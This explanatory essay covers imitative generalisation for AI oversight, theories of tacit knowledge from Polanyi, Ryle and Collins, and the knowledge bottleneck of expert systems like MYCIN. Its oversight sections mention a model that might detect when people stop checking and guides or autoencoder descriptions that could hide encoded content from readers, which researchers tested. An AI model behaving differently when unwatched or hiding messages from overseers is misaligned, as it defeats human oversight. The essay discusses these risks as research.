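### What text conveys badly

Barnes had several doubts about using text. One was that a guide covering everything a capable model has learned would be far longer than a person could read for any single question.

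Searching over texts is also hard. Training a neural network relies on a gradient, which shows for every weight whether a small increase would help. Text has no gradient, since nothing lies halfway between "pointed ears" and "floppy ears". Christiano suggests having people propose guides or make small changes to existing ones, and training a model to imitate how they explore. The search can then adjust that model's internal numbers, which do change smoothly, and the model turns them into text. This helps only if learning to imitate the exploration is fairly easy and this search is easier than searching for a good network directly. He found both plausible, but warned that one of these technical problems could still make the method uncompetitive with ordinary training.

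Barnes's biggest worry was that words may convey some kinds of knowledge very badly. A breed of dog is probably much easier to teach with examples than with a description, and a worker ticking off features on a list may never recognise it as quickly as someone who knows the breed. Pictures would help, so a guide to dogs could include a diagram for each breed, but this relies on people being unusually good at seeing. In the interview with Filan, Barnes considered putting into text everything that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has learned. She expected the search to be "horribly inefficient" and the reader to have no idea what was going on. It is also hard to think what diagrams would show in that case.

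### A neural network with notes

Her alternative guide is a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might read "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears", and another "the final neuron responds to huskies". The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. People judge whether the network and its notes are plausible, then run the network on a photo, read the notes on whichever parts respond, and decide on a label. The search can start from a network already trained on D, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise ears and tails from scratch.

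Barnes compares this with a blind person who has to label photos. If the guide is pure text, they have to follow enormously long instructions, going through the numbers for each pixel and calculating where the edges are. If they have a network with notes, they can learn that the parts for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail have all responded, and conclude that the photo probably shows a husky. The network does the difficult step of seeing, and the words only have to describe its results.

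This leaves part of the skill uncodified and adds the risk that the notes are wrong. If a note describes a boat detector as a pointed-ear detector, people who rely on it will mislabel dogs, and the second term will fall. But if a note describes a snow detector as a husky detector, people will still label every photo in D correctly, and they can catch the mistake only by looking at the structure. If a high value from the snow detector can produce the answer "husky" without any contribution from ears, coat or tail, they should find the guide implausible.

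An even simpler guide would be a single instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. Barnes told Filan that this guide fits D extremely well but puts people back where they started, with a network they have to trust on D′. So they must give a low prior to any guide that amounts to trusting a black box, and the search needs a way to find the more readable guide that beats it. This seemed possible but confusing to Barnes, who said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind yet that would work.

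Here the proposal comes close to microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which researchers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation searches for a readable object directly instead of extracting one from a trained network. It also has a definite test of success, which is whether people who rely on the notes get the right answers. Both approaches fail if no readable object can capture what the network has learned.

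### Guides too long for one reader

In its more ambitious form, *z* is a library of books containing facts and rules of thumb. No worker could read it all, so Christiano suggests amplification, or a debate between two models over what to predict if everything in the library is true. The debaters would quote short passages, and the person judging would need to understand only those passages.

The library might run to trillions of words, too many to write down, so he proposes a further model that produces any passage on request. He doubts that this would work with one continuous text and prefers a tree, in which each large idea is broken into slightly simpler ones until a person can read the result. The tree has the same structure as the library entries with lists of dependencies, and the same weakness when a single step needs many unfamiliar ideas at once.

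A year after the original proposal, a reader asked Christiano in the comments whether the method required squeezing D into something small. He replied that network weights are already a condensed version of D, so a guide only has to compete with the weights and could be about the same size. But he had become less hopeful about compressing a guide that would otherwise be much larger than a network. He thought a competitive guide would have to look quite a lot like the weights. He called the task really hard and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

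At one word per weight, a guide to a network with 100 billion weights would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 760 years without a break. Dividing it among short-context workers who each read for ten minutes would require about 40 million of them. Christiano set this difficulty aside and first asked whether a person with plenty of time could use such a guide at all. If not, dividing the reading among more people won't help. If the guide has to resemble the weights, interpretability research must do most of the work, and imitative generalisation mainly adds a way of scoring the results.

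### What an overseer gains

The guide is supposed to help oversight because people can inspect what the predictions rest on. In imitative generalisation, people make the predictions using the guide, or a model imitates them. If a reviewer finds the snow rule in the guide and removes it, the people who were relying on it will answer differently. A reader suggested the simpler scheme of training a model to explain its predictions and penalising any explanation that sounds suspicious. Barnes replied that nothing would force the explanations to match the reasoning behind the predictions.

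A guide could also supply evidence that is hard to produce through debate. Suppose two models are debating whether to solve a physics problem by considering forces or energy, and one claims that energy has worked better on problems of this kind. To check this, the judge would have to go back through all the data, and do so again for every similar claim. If a tested guide covers when each method works, the debaters can cite the relevant passage instead. Barnes told Filan that, for this reason, she usually thought of debate as running on top of imitative generalisation.

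The method gives less assurance about rare failures. Commenting on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on *N* human answers and then gives 10*N* more, where each answer it gives, in training or afterwards, has a 1/(10*N*) chance of being catastrophic. Such a model has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good answers only on average. He still thought this was progress, because testers need a way to recognise bad answers before they can hunt for rare failures. He also expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

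Another gap arises if D′ is not a fixed pool of questions. A model in use can face conditions that did not exist when people answered their sample, and a capable model might learn to detect when people are no longer checking. The final model imitates people who have a readable guide, but its own weights are as unreadable as any other network's.

### Hidden content in a readable guide

People who inspect the guide may not notice all the information in it. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested that a large guide might contain patterns that no human reader would notice but that would teach the prediction model facts about D. For example, the words could look like advice about dogs while their order or spelling encoded other information.

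Christiano replied that decoding such patterns doesn't help the prediction model, because it is trained only to predict what people would say after reading the guide, not to get the answers in D right. If a pattern doesn't affect what people say, a good imitation of them will ignore it.

This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on the imitation being good. The search scores guides with a model of the readers, so it may find a text that affects the model in a way it wouldn't affect a person. Having people judge new guides during the search should correct many of these errors, though perhaps not all, for the same reason that adversarial examples remain.

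*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested for hidden content in a setting where it would have been more useful. The researchers trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first describes an activation, a list of numbers from inside the original model, in words. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both are trained to make the recovery accurate, so any private code they could develop would help. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and added a penalty during the main training.

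To look for a code, they changed the descriptions without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing them, shuffling the bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depended on wording or order, but the accuracy of the recovery fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences or removing contradictions reduced accuracy much more, but both also remove content that anyone can read.

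This is encouraging because the second copy apparently learned very little of a code, even though a code would have helped it. But each description is short and covers only one activation, while a guide the size of a library would have many more places to hide something. Stronger pressure on accuracy might also change the result.

The text also had more ordinary faults. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions made false claims about what the original model had been reading, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. For example, a passage about Korean historical records led to a description that named a specific chronicle the passage never mentioned. The general theme was right more often than the details. The quality of the writing declined steadily, which is unsurprising because nothing in the training rewarded good writing. The descriptions still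 left 20–40% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

Nobody scored these descriptions for plausibility, so they had no equivalent of the first term in Christiano's objective. Adding such a score might reduce the false claims, though a wrong chronicle from the right country can sound believable. Readers can still use an unreliable text for leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

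### Judging many claims at once

The remaining objection is that prior(*z*) is hard for people to estimate. They are bad at assigning probabilities even to simple statements, and a guide may contain thousands of claims that affect one another. If 1,000 claims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they all follow from a single assumption, that chance could be as high as 99%. People therefore have to know how the claims depend on one another to judge the guide as a whole.

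Barnes replied that there is nothing better to use. If people using amplification decide that a neural network's prior is better than their own, they can adopt it. They can also judge whether a particular change makes the guide more or less plausible without putting a number on the whole guide. She was unsure how serious an obstacle the interactions would be in practice.

Comparing changes makes the task smaller, but a short-context reasoner may still see too few claims at once to notice a problem. For example, a guide might make three claims about two fair coins: the first shows heads, the second shows heads, and the two match. Each claim has a probability of 1/2, each pair of claims 1/4, and all three together 1/4. If the last claim were "the two differ" instead, every single claim and every pair would have the same probability as before, but the three could not all be true. Workers who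 see two claims at a time can't tell the consistent guide from the contradictory one. With more coins, the same construction produces pairs of guides that workers can't tell apart even if they see three claims at a time, or ten.

Geoffrey Irving gives a reason to doubt that each claim in a real, model-generated guide would depend on only a handful of others. A model can usually move in small steps even between unrelated sentences, for example from a description of huskies to the statement that ripe tomatoes are red, with each sentence closely related to its neighbours. A claim can therefore depend on a great many nearby claims, and there is no natural place to cut the guide into independent pieces that different workers could judge separately.

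The method might still work, because a contradiction can be easy to point out even when it is hard to find. A debater who has spotted the problem with the two coins only needs to put the three claims side by side. With a thousand coins and a claim about whether the number of heads is even, the debater could keep a running count and let each worker check one step. It is an open question whether the contradictions in a realistic guide would also break down into such short steps.

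## Polanyi, Ryle and Collins on what cannot be written down

Imitative generalisation gives a way to measure how much of a skill a text fails to convey, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists. The best-known explanation comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher of science. He set it out at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

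Polanyi's main example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a large crowd but cannot say how they do it. The essay *Tacit knowledge* (2020) notes that Polanyi readily admitted it is hard to say exactly what his slogan means.

### From the parts to the whole

Polanyi explains tacit knowing in terms of attention. When someone looks at an object, small contractions of their eye muscles affect what they see, but they are aware of those contractions only through the object. Similarly, someone who recognises a face relies on its features without attending to them. In *Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi calls the clues "proximal" and the whole they add up to "distal", and says that in tacit knowing people attend from the clues to the whole.

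When people shift their attention back to the clues, they can lose their grasp of the whole. A word starts to sound meaningless to someone who repeats it many times while concentrating on the movements of their tongue. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to keep playing. Polanyi thought the damage was temporary, and that studying the details can even improve a performance once the player stops concentrating on them.

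For a team of short-context reasoners, this worry applies to how they divide the work as well as to wording. If recognising a face means relying on all its features at once, a team that gives each feature to a different worker can't recognise the face. The radiologist who sees only a few pixels of a scan has the same problem.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

It is one thing to claim that experts have not stated the rules they follow, and another to claim that no statement could replace their skill. Polanyi's example of riding a bicycle shows how far apart these are. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and riding in a curve pushes them back upright. For a bicycle leaning at an angle *θ* and moving at speed *v*, the curve that keeps it balanced has radius

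*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a lean of 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres.

Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, but Polanyi gave a version of it. He observed that knowing it doesn't enable anyone to ride. Nobody can work out a radius in the moment before they fall, and riding involves factors the rule leaves out.

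So it is true that cyclists haven't stated their rules, but someone building a library could treat that as work still to be done. The claim that no statement could replace the skill needs a separate argument. Riders don't learn to balance from the formula, but this is weak evidence for the claim, because an engineer can build a machine that uses such formulas to stay upright. The formula doesn't help the rider mainly because people calculate too slowly.

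Polanyi accepted that people can communicate much of their tacit knowledge. He discussed a police method in which a witness chooses a nose, a mouth and other features from a large collection of pictures, and the police combine them into a reasonable likeness. But the witness still has to match the features they remember to the pictures, and can't say how they do that. He also thought that an engineer who can explain a machine understands it more deeply than a skilled user does, although studying the theory of the motor car isn't enough to teach someone to drive.

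In both examples, people codify more, but the user still needs some skill that nobody has codified. The argument that this must always happen predates Polanyi and began as a puzzle about logic.

### Rules for applying rules

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Carroll imagines a Tortoise who accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise doesn't yet accept that the two sides must therefore be equal to each other, so Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. They add another statement to cover that step, then another. Some months later they have reached a thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several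 million more.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle turned the puzzle into a general argument about skill. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, describes a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all, can recite them on demand, and may still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it. If it does, he may not see that it applies, or how. The argument runs as follows:

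1. Suppose that doing something skilfully always means consulting a rule and then applying it.
2. People can apply a rule well or badly, since they have to choose the right rule, recognise that the case falls under it and work out what it requires.
3. Applying a rule is therefore itself something that people do with more or less skill.
4. By the supposition, applying a rule skilfully means consulting a further rule about how to apply it.
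5. That further rule also needs applying, which calls for yet another, and so on without end.
6. Nobody could then begin to do anything skilfully. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to borrowing. If nobody had any money to start with, nobody could get a loan. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same argument in *Acting Automatically*, using the example of an instruction manual. To follow it, a reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. A second manual could explain this, but the reader would need to know how to follow that one too.

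To follow the sample library entry for the Hessian–vector product, a reader also has to know that "a very small number" means something like a thousandth and not a half. An editor could add a line saying so, but the reader would have to know how to apply that line too.

Every library therefore needs a reader who brings some competence that isn't written in it. But the competence readers need can vary from one library to another, so this doesn't show that any particular skill is impossible to write down. Similarly, every dictionary explains words with other words, so its readers must already know some of them, but there is no word that every dictionary has to leave unexplained. Ryle would have agreed, since he held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, as Aristotle did for reasoning and Mrs Beeton for cooking.

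The argument also doesn't establish a minimum level of skill that the reader must already have. A computer's processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits are arranged, without consulting instructions for adding, and programmers build everything else from a limited set of such operations. If a team's workers need only that much competence, the regress doesn't prevent the team from getting answers. But these workers would be human transistors, carrying out steps without understanding them. Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces performances that need no intelligence, from training, which teaches people to judge and correct their own work. The inspectors who have to understand what the rules do need training.

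Ryle thought written rules belong in manuals for novices, who rely on them until practice makes them unnecessary. A short-context reasoner is a novice at everything it didn't know when it started. A library may help it as much as it would help any beginner, but the reasoner's context runs out before it has practised enough to do without the rules.

Ryle thought that even plain facts need practice. Someone might recite a list of road distances from Oxford yet be unable to use a map to correct another person's estimate. He calls this museum-possession of knowledge, as opposed to workshop-possession. A worker who has just fetched a definition has museum-possession of it, and has a few minutes to learn to use it.

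### Knowing how as a kind of knowing that

Some philosophers reject Ryle's regress argument. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride.

Stanley and Williamson argue that the regress depends on two premises. The first is that whoever does something uses knowledge of how to do it, which is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how. The second is that whoever uses their knowledge of a fact has to contemplate that fact, which is plausible only if contemplating can happen automatically, as when someone turns a doorknob without reminding themselves that this is how doors open. But then contemplating is not an intentional action, so people don't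 need to know how to do it, and the regress stops. The teaching notes *Stanley and Williamson* explain that no consistent reading of the two premises keeps the regress going.

Defenders of Ryle reply that this objection misunderstands what he was arguing against. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that intelligence requires separate inner acts of grasping truths, and critics cannot recast his argument as one about mental states that silently guide people.

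Ryle's regress applies to libraries whichever side is right about minds. Stanley and Williamson avoid it by arguing that knowledge can guide someone who isn't contemplating it. But a library entry can't guide anyone until they decide to look it up and then read it, and they can do both badly.

Stanley and Williamson also hold that the same fact can be known in more than one way, and that knowing how requires knowing it in a practical way. Someone who watches a cyclist and hears "that is a way for you to ride" learns the fact but still can't ride. So even if a skill consists in knowing a fact, a written concept that states the fact may not pass on the skill. In a later paper, *Skill* (2017), they also emphasise how much knowledge depends on skill. One of their examples is a scientist who knows that one theory is better than another through her skill at assessing theories.

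### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

These arguments leave open which knowledge is hard to write down, and why. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, has spent decades studying how scientists learn to copy one another's experiments, and has also applied the idea of tacit knowledge to expert systems. In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what makes it hard to state.

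Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It may go unsaid because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says this knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason" and that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.

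Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people can, in principle, make this explicit too, and he counts building a machine as one way to do it. The kind of body and brain riders happen to have keeps them from balancing by following a rule. He gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would take about two and a half times as long to topple as on Earth, so a rider would have more time to follow a rule.

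Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, reports that Collins calls individuals parasites on it. Collins believes it is the only kind of tacit knowledge that people can't make explicit. He adds "as far as we can foresee", because some genius may one day explain how social life works. His example is a master baker. A machine can do much of the baking, but it can't judge how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be, because that depends on what people accept. Likewise, a martial artist could win by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but that wouldn't be a right move.

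Collins stresses that most activities involve all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and that they feel the same to someone who lacks them, because in each case the learner has to spend time with a person who knows. So when a reader fails with a written guide, the failure doesn't show which kind was missing. Someone who bakes a bad loaf from a recipe may need a fact the author left out, more practice with their hands or a better sense of what customers like, and only the missing fact is easy to add to a library.

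### Lasers that would not work

Collins's first study followed the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) covers seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each for the names of others, and found no more when he checked the list against a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a set of grant applications and a citation search. He interviewed members of all seven in 1971, and later members of the five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. The case suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had learned the skill by whether its laser worked.

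Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Many laboratories still failed after a first visit and had to phone or go back.

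A detail as small as the length of a wire could determine whether the laser worked. A circuit diagram shows that a wire connects the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long it should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains that people working from a diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

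In another case, the builders of one model supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found it impossible to machine them that precisely. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked completely. Collins estimated that working together could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

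These findings are weaker evidence for unwritable knowledge than they first appear, and Collins later classed much of what the laser builders knew as relational. "Keep the wire short" and "rough electrodes will do" are easy to write down once someone knows they matter. Some of the scientists also withheld information by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said what you publish is never enough to let anyone else repeat the work.

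The study couldn't measure how much difference contact made, since nobody assigned some laboratories to work from text and others to receive visits. Collins also acknowledged that the field was probably unusually favorable to his case, because it was new and experimental. While he was writing, a far more detailed article appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it. Its members began by phoning the authors. Collins didn't yet know whether they would succeed.

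The finding that the experts didn't understand their own lasers is harder to dismiss. One researcher had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. A British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, and gave up when it failed. People who don't know which variable matters can't write it down, however willing they are to help.

### How long a crystal rings

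Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), looked at a measurement that one group could make and others could not. The quality factor, or Q, of a crystal describes how slowly its vibrations die away. If the crystal vibrates *f* times a second, the vibrations shrink to about 37% of their original size after *Q*/(π*f*) seconds. At 40,000 vibrations a second, that takes about 13 minutes for a Q of 10⁸ and less than 3 minutes for a Q of 2 × 10⁷.

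Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Until 1999, no one else had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian results.

A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian scientist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks testing a piece of Russian sapphire on 20 different suspensions and measured no Q above 2 × 10⁷. Checkhov later found that the piece was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, after another week working with him, the group measured a Q of over 10⁸. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

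Collins interviewed the scientists and watched some of the work in Glasgow. These were the main changes the group made after working with Checkhov:

| Part of the method | Earlier practice in Glasgow | Checkhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Thread holding the crystal | Steel piano wire | Very fine silk, with tungsten wire for a final measurement |
| Length of the thread | Similar to a full-scale detector | As short as possible, so that the thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal |
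| Pumping out air before each run | About 2½ hours | About half as long, with the best vacuum saved for the final run |
| Grease on the thread | A laboratory vacuum grease | Lard, or grease from behind the experimenter's ear |
| When to believe a result | After a morning of similar readings | After days of tiny adjustments |

As the table shows, people can write down much of this. The Moscow group's book had already mentioned pork fat, and its diagram showed a very short thread, though readers could easily assume the drawing was simplified. But a table can't convey how much grease to use. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and could say only that there was a "feel" for it. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing or pointing.

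Personal contact may not have been necessary. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had reproduced the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire.

The Glasgow group thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. Collins suggests that authors could write some of this down by reporting how hard a measurement was. In his made-up example, a team took 17 months and about 165 runs to get its first success, and now needs around 7 runs for each new sample.

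This would be very useful to workers who hand over every few minutes. If each run has a one-in-seven chance of success, a team doing everything right will still fail its first three runs 63% of the time, and it takes 20 runs for the chance of unbroken failure to drop below 5%. A worker who knows this can write "keep going" in the handover note after three failures, instead of "this doesn't work".

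### Whether it comes down to cost

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that what stays tacit depends largely on the cost of codifying it. The TEA laser fits this view quite well, because only a few laboratories wanted to build one, and the people who could have written a full guide would mainly have been helping their competitors.

A concept library for AI systems would change both of these conditions. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write an entry that saves each reader 10 minutes. After 240 readers, the entry has saved as much time as it took to write. That is a lot of readers for a narrow scientific specialty, but very few for a system that makes millions of model calls. Copies of one worker also have no rivals to keep secrets from. If the economists are right, such a system should be able to codify a great deal that scientists have left unsaid.

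But finding out what to write can take far more work than writing it down. Once somebody knew that the length of the wire mattered, recording it took a few seconds. Before that, they had an open-ended research problem, and nobody could have said how much work it would take to solve. Collins accepts that this kind of ignorance often disappears as a field matures, but adds that as long as science keeps developing, new experiments will keep passing through a stage at which nobody fully understands them. A team trying to do original research would spend much of its time at this stage.

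Ryle's regress also implies that a text is easy to use only for people who already know how to read it. If they first need three years of training, that time has to be counted as well.

Collins and the economists disagree more deeply about collective knowledge, because Collins doesn't think people can reach an explicit account of it in small steps from what they know now. An economist could reply that writing it down is just very expensive at present. If so, editors should be able to keep narrowing the gap between what experts and readers can do as a library gains readers, whereas on Collins's view part of the gap will remain however many readers there are.

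### What a text-only reader already has

For a language model that only reads and writes text, the three kinds of tacit knowledge present very different obstacles.

Relational knowledge remains a serious gap. Training on published text doesn't supply what authors left out, whether deliberately or because they never thought to mention it. Two people in a laboratory fix this by watching each other work, but a short-context reasoner may never have contact with whoever wrote a library entry. It can still record where it got stuck, so that an editor can add the missing sentence. This is probably the easiest kind of gap for a library to close, provided that the reasoner fails visibly. If an entry leads to a wrong but plausible answer, no one will know to correct it.

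Somatic knowledge is mostly irrelevant to a text-only reasoner, which has no body to balance. It matters when the model has to guide a person through a physical task, which researchers have tested with novices in a wet laboratory. A machine may also be able to use a rule that a person has no time to apply, as it can with the bicycle formula.

Collins considers collective knowledge the hardest kind to write down, but a language model may already have a lot of it. He pointed out in 1974 that solving an equation depends on conventions nobody spells out. For example, *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, but a capital or italic *x* may mean something different. He argued that a list of such conventions would grow towards a list of every past use of *x*, and readers still wouldn't know how to use it next time. A library for a present-day model doesn't need to include these conventions,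 because the model already handles *x* correctly.

In the sapphire paper, Collins gave another example, the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language. He wrote that people can pass this on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models now have this ability without having served an apprenticeship in person, which counts against the idea that a learner must spend time with people who have the skill. But their success does little to show that the skill can be written down, because nobody gave them a full set of rules. They learned by imitating an enormous amount of text, which is much closer to emulation than to instruction, and the skill is now in weights that people can't read as rules.

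Collins would object to calling this knowledge. He argues that machines can do things but shouldn't be said to know anything, because they don't share our social and intentional life. The choice of word may not matter if all we want is correct answers, but it matters more when standards are still forming. Mathematicians in a new field, for instance, gradually come to agree on which results are worth having, and each learns this by having some proposals welcomed and others ignored. A model that finished training before the field existed has learned none of these standards, and a worker that lasts 15 minutes can't take part in forming them for long.

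A library could record the field's past decisions as worked cases, and the worker might infer the standard from them. This would again be emulation, and reading the cases would use up some of the worker's 15 minutes. If 10 cases are enough to learn the standard, the worker can probably manage, but if it takes a thousand, the worker will need a different kind of help.

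## What expert systems showed about the cost of writing knowledge down

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to write down working expertise on a large scale by building expert systems, which are programs that solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge that specialists supply. Some of these programmers kept careful records of how much work this took. The computer could fill in almost nothing for itself, so the records show how much work writing takes when nearly everything has to be written down.

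### How a rule-based system reasons

To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviews an expert, learns enough of the field's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, and turns the answers into if-then rules. A separate program decides which rules to apply to each case. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, kept its several hundred rules apart from the code that used them, so people could add a rule without rewriting the program.

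*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN team's book on the project, shows an engineer typing in a typical rule. Under the rule, an organism is probably a bacteroides, a common gut bacterium, if it is rod-shaped and gram-negative (unable to hold a standard violet stain), grows without oxygen, came from the patient's blood, and probably entered the body through the gut. The engineer rated the conclusion 9 on a scale of 1 to 10, and MYCIN stored this as a certainty factor of 0.9.

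MYCIN reasons backwards from the question it has to answer. To follow an inference by hand, we can add a made-up rule that a patient who has just had bowel surgery has, with a certainty of 0.7, an infection that entered through the gut.

1. The goal is to identify the organism. MYCIN looks up the rules that reach conclusions about identity and finds the bacteroides rule.
2. It asks the doctor where the sample came from, what the stain showed and whether the organism grows without oxygen. The doctor is certain of all the answers, and they fit the rule.
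3. How the organism entered the body is still unknown, so this becomes a new goal. MYCIN finds the surgery rule and asks about surgery. The doctor answers yes, which gives the gut a certainty of 0.7.
4. A rule is only as certain as its weakest condition, so MYCIN multiplies 0.9 by 0.7 and gets 0.63 for bacteroides.
5. If a separate rule supports bacteroides with a certainty of 0.4, it closes 40% of the remaining gap to 1. The total is 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.78.

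A doctor who asks why MYCIN wants to know about surgery sees the surgery rule. Asking why again brings up the bacteroides rule.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) names three central problems of knowledge engineering: acquiring expert knowledge, representing it and using it. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had met the acquisition problem while building DENDRAL, a chemistry program. An early version had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, and someone had to edit the code whenever a new element came up. The group easily fixed this by storing facts separately, but acquiring the knowledge remained slow. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book, the MYCIN team called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in building expert systems.

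The bottleneck was several problems, which don't all have the same remedy. One was getting experts to say what they do. The MYCIN team found this hardest at the start, when expert and engineer had to settle which things to name and how they were related. The words experts use with a novice are often too coarse for expert-level work. Their first rules tended to be too general, and they found it much easier to correct a rule after seeing the program make a mistake on a particular patient. Drawing on one company's experience, d'Agapeyeff suggested in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* that elicitation can be fairly simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise.

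The engineer then had to fit what the expert said into the notation. A MYCIN rule recorded only that some facts were evidence for another. The definition "all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods", the causal claim "streptomycin can cause deafness" and the statistical link between meningitis outbreaks and crowded housing all took the same form. Experts were also unwilling or unable to give separate numbers for how likely an infection was and how dangerous it would be to miss it, so the certainty factor mixed the two. A missing concept was a worse problem because adding rules could not fix it. For example, rules about ball-and-stick models of molecules cannot answer chemistry questions that depend on where the electrons are. The team admitted that they were always tempted to add more rules before rethinking the framework, which made them slow to notice when the framework was the problem.

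Adding a rule also meant finding out how it interacted with the old ones. The team had hoped experts could write each rule without looking at the rest, but this was only partly possible. MYCIN ignored any possibility whose certainty did not rise above 0.2. Two rules that each support streptococcus at 0.1 combine to 0.19, so MYCIN would still ignore it. An expert who didn't know about the cut-off could not have predicted this. Twenty rules at 0.2, however, combine to 0.99, even if they all describe the same underlying sign. The team still wanted some overlap, because it let MYCIN reach the right answer when a fact or a rule was missing.

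The engineer reran old cases after each change to catch bad interactions, took any new errors back to the expert, and repeated this until nothing broke. The team built a library of test cases that could run overnight. They had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts. Their best solution was to make one person the "czar" of the knowledge base, responsible for keeping it coherent.

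The fourth difficulty was keeping the whole collection current. In one of MYCIN's test cases, the recommended treatment had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. But medical knowledge changes more slowly than a manufacturer's product list, and the fullest record of this problem comes from industry.

### MYCIN and the specialists

MYCIN is the best evidence that all this work could produce high-quality advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a doctor unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each recommended drugs based on the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing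 who had made them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority, out of 10 | Treatable infections left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
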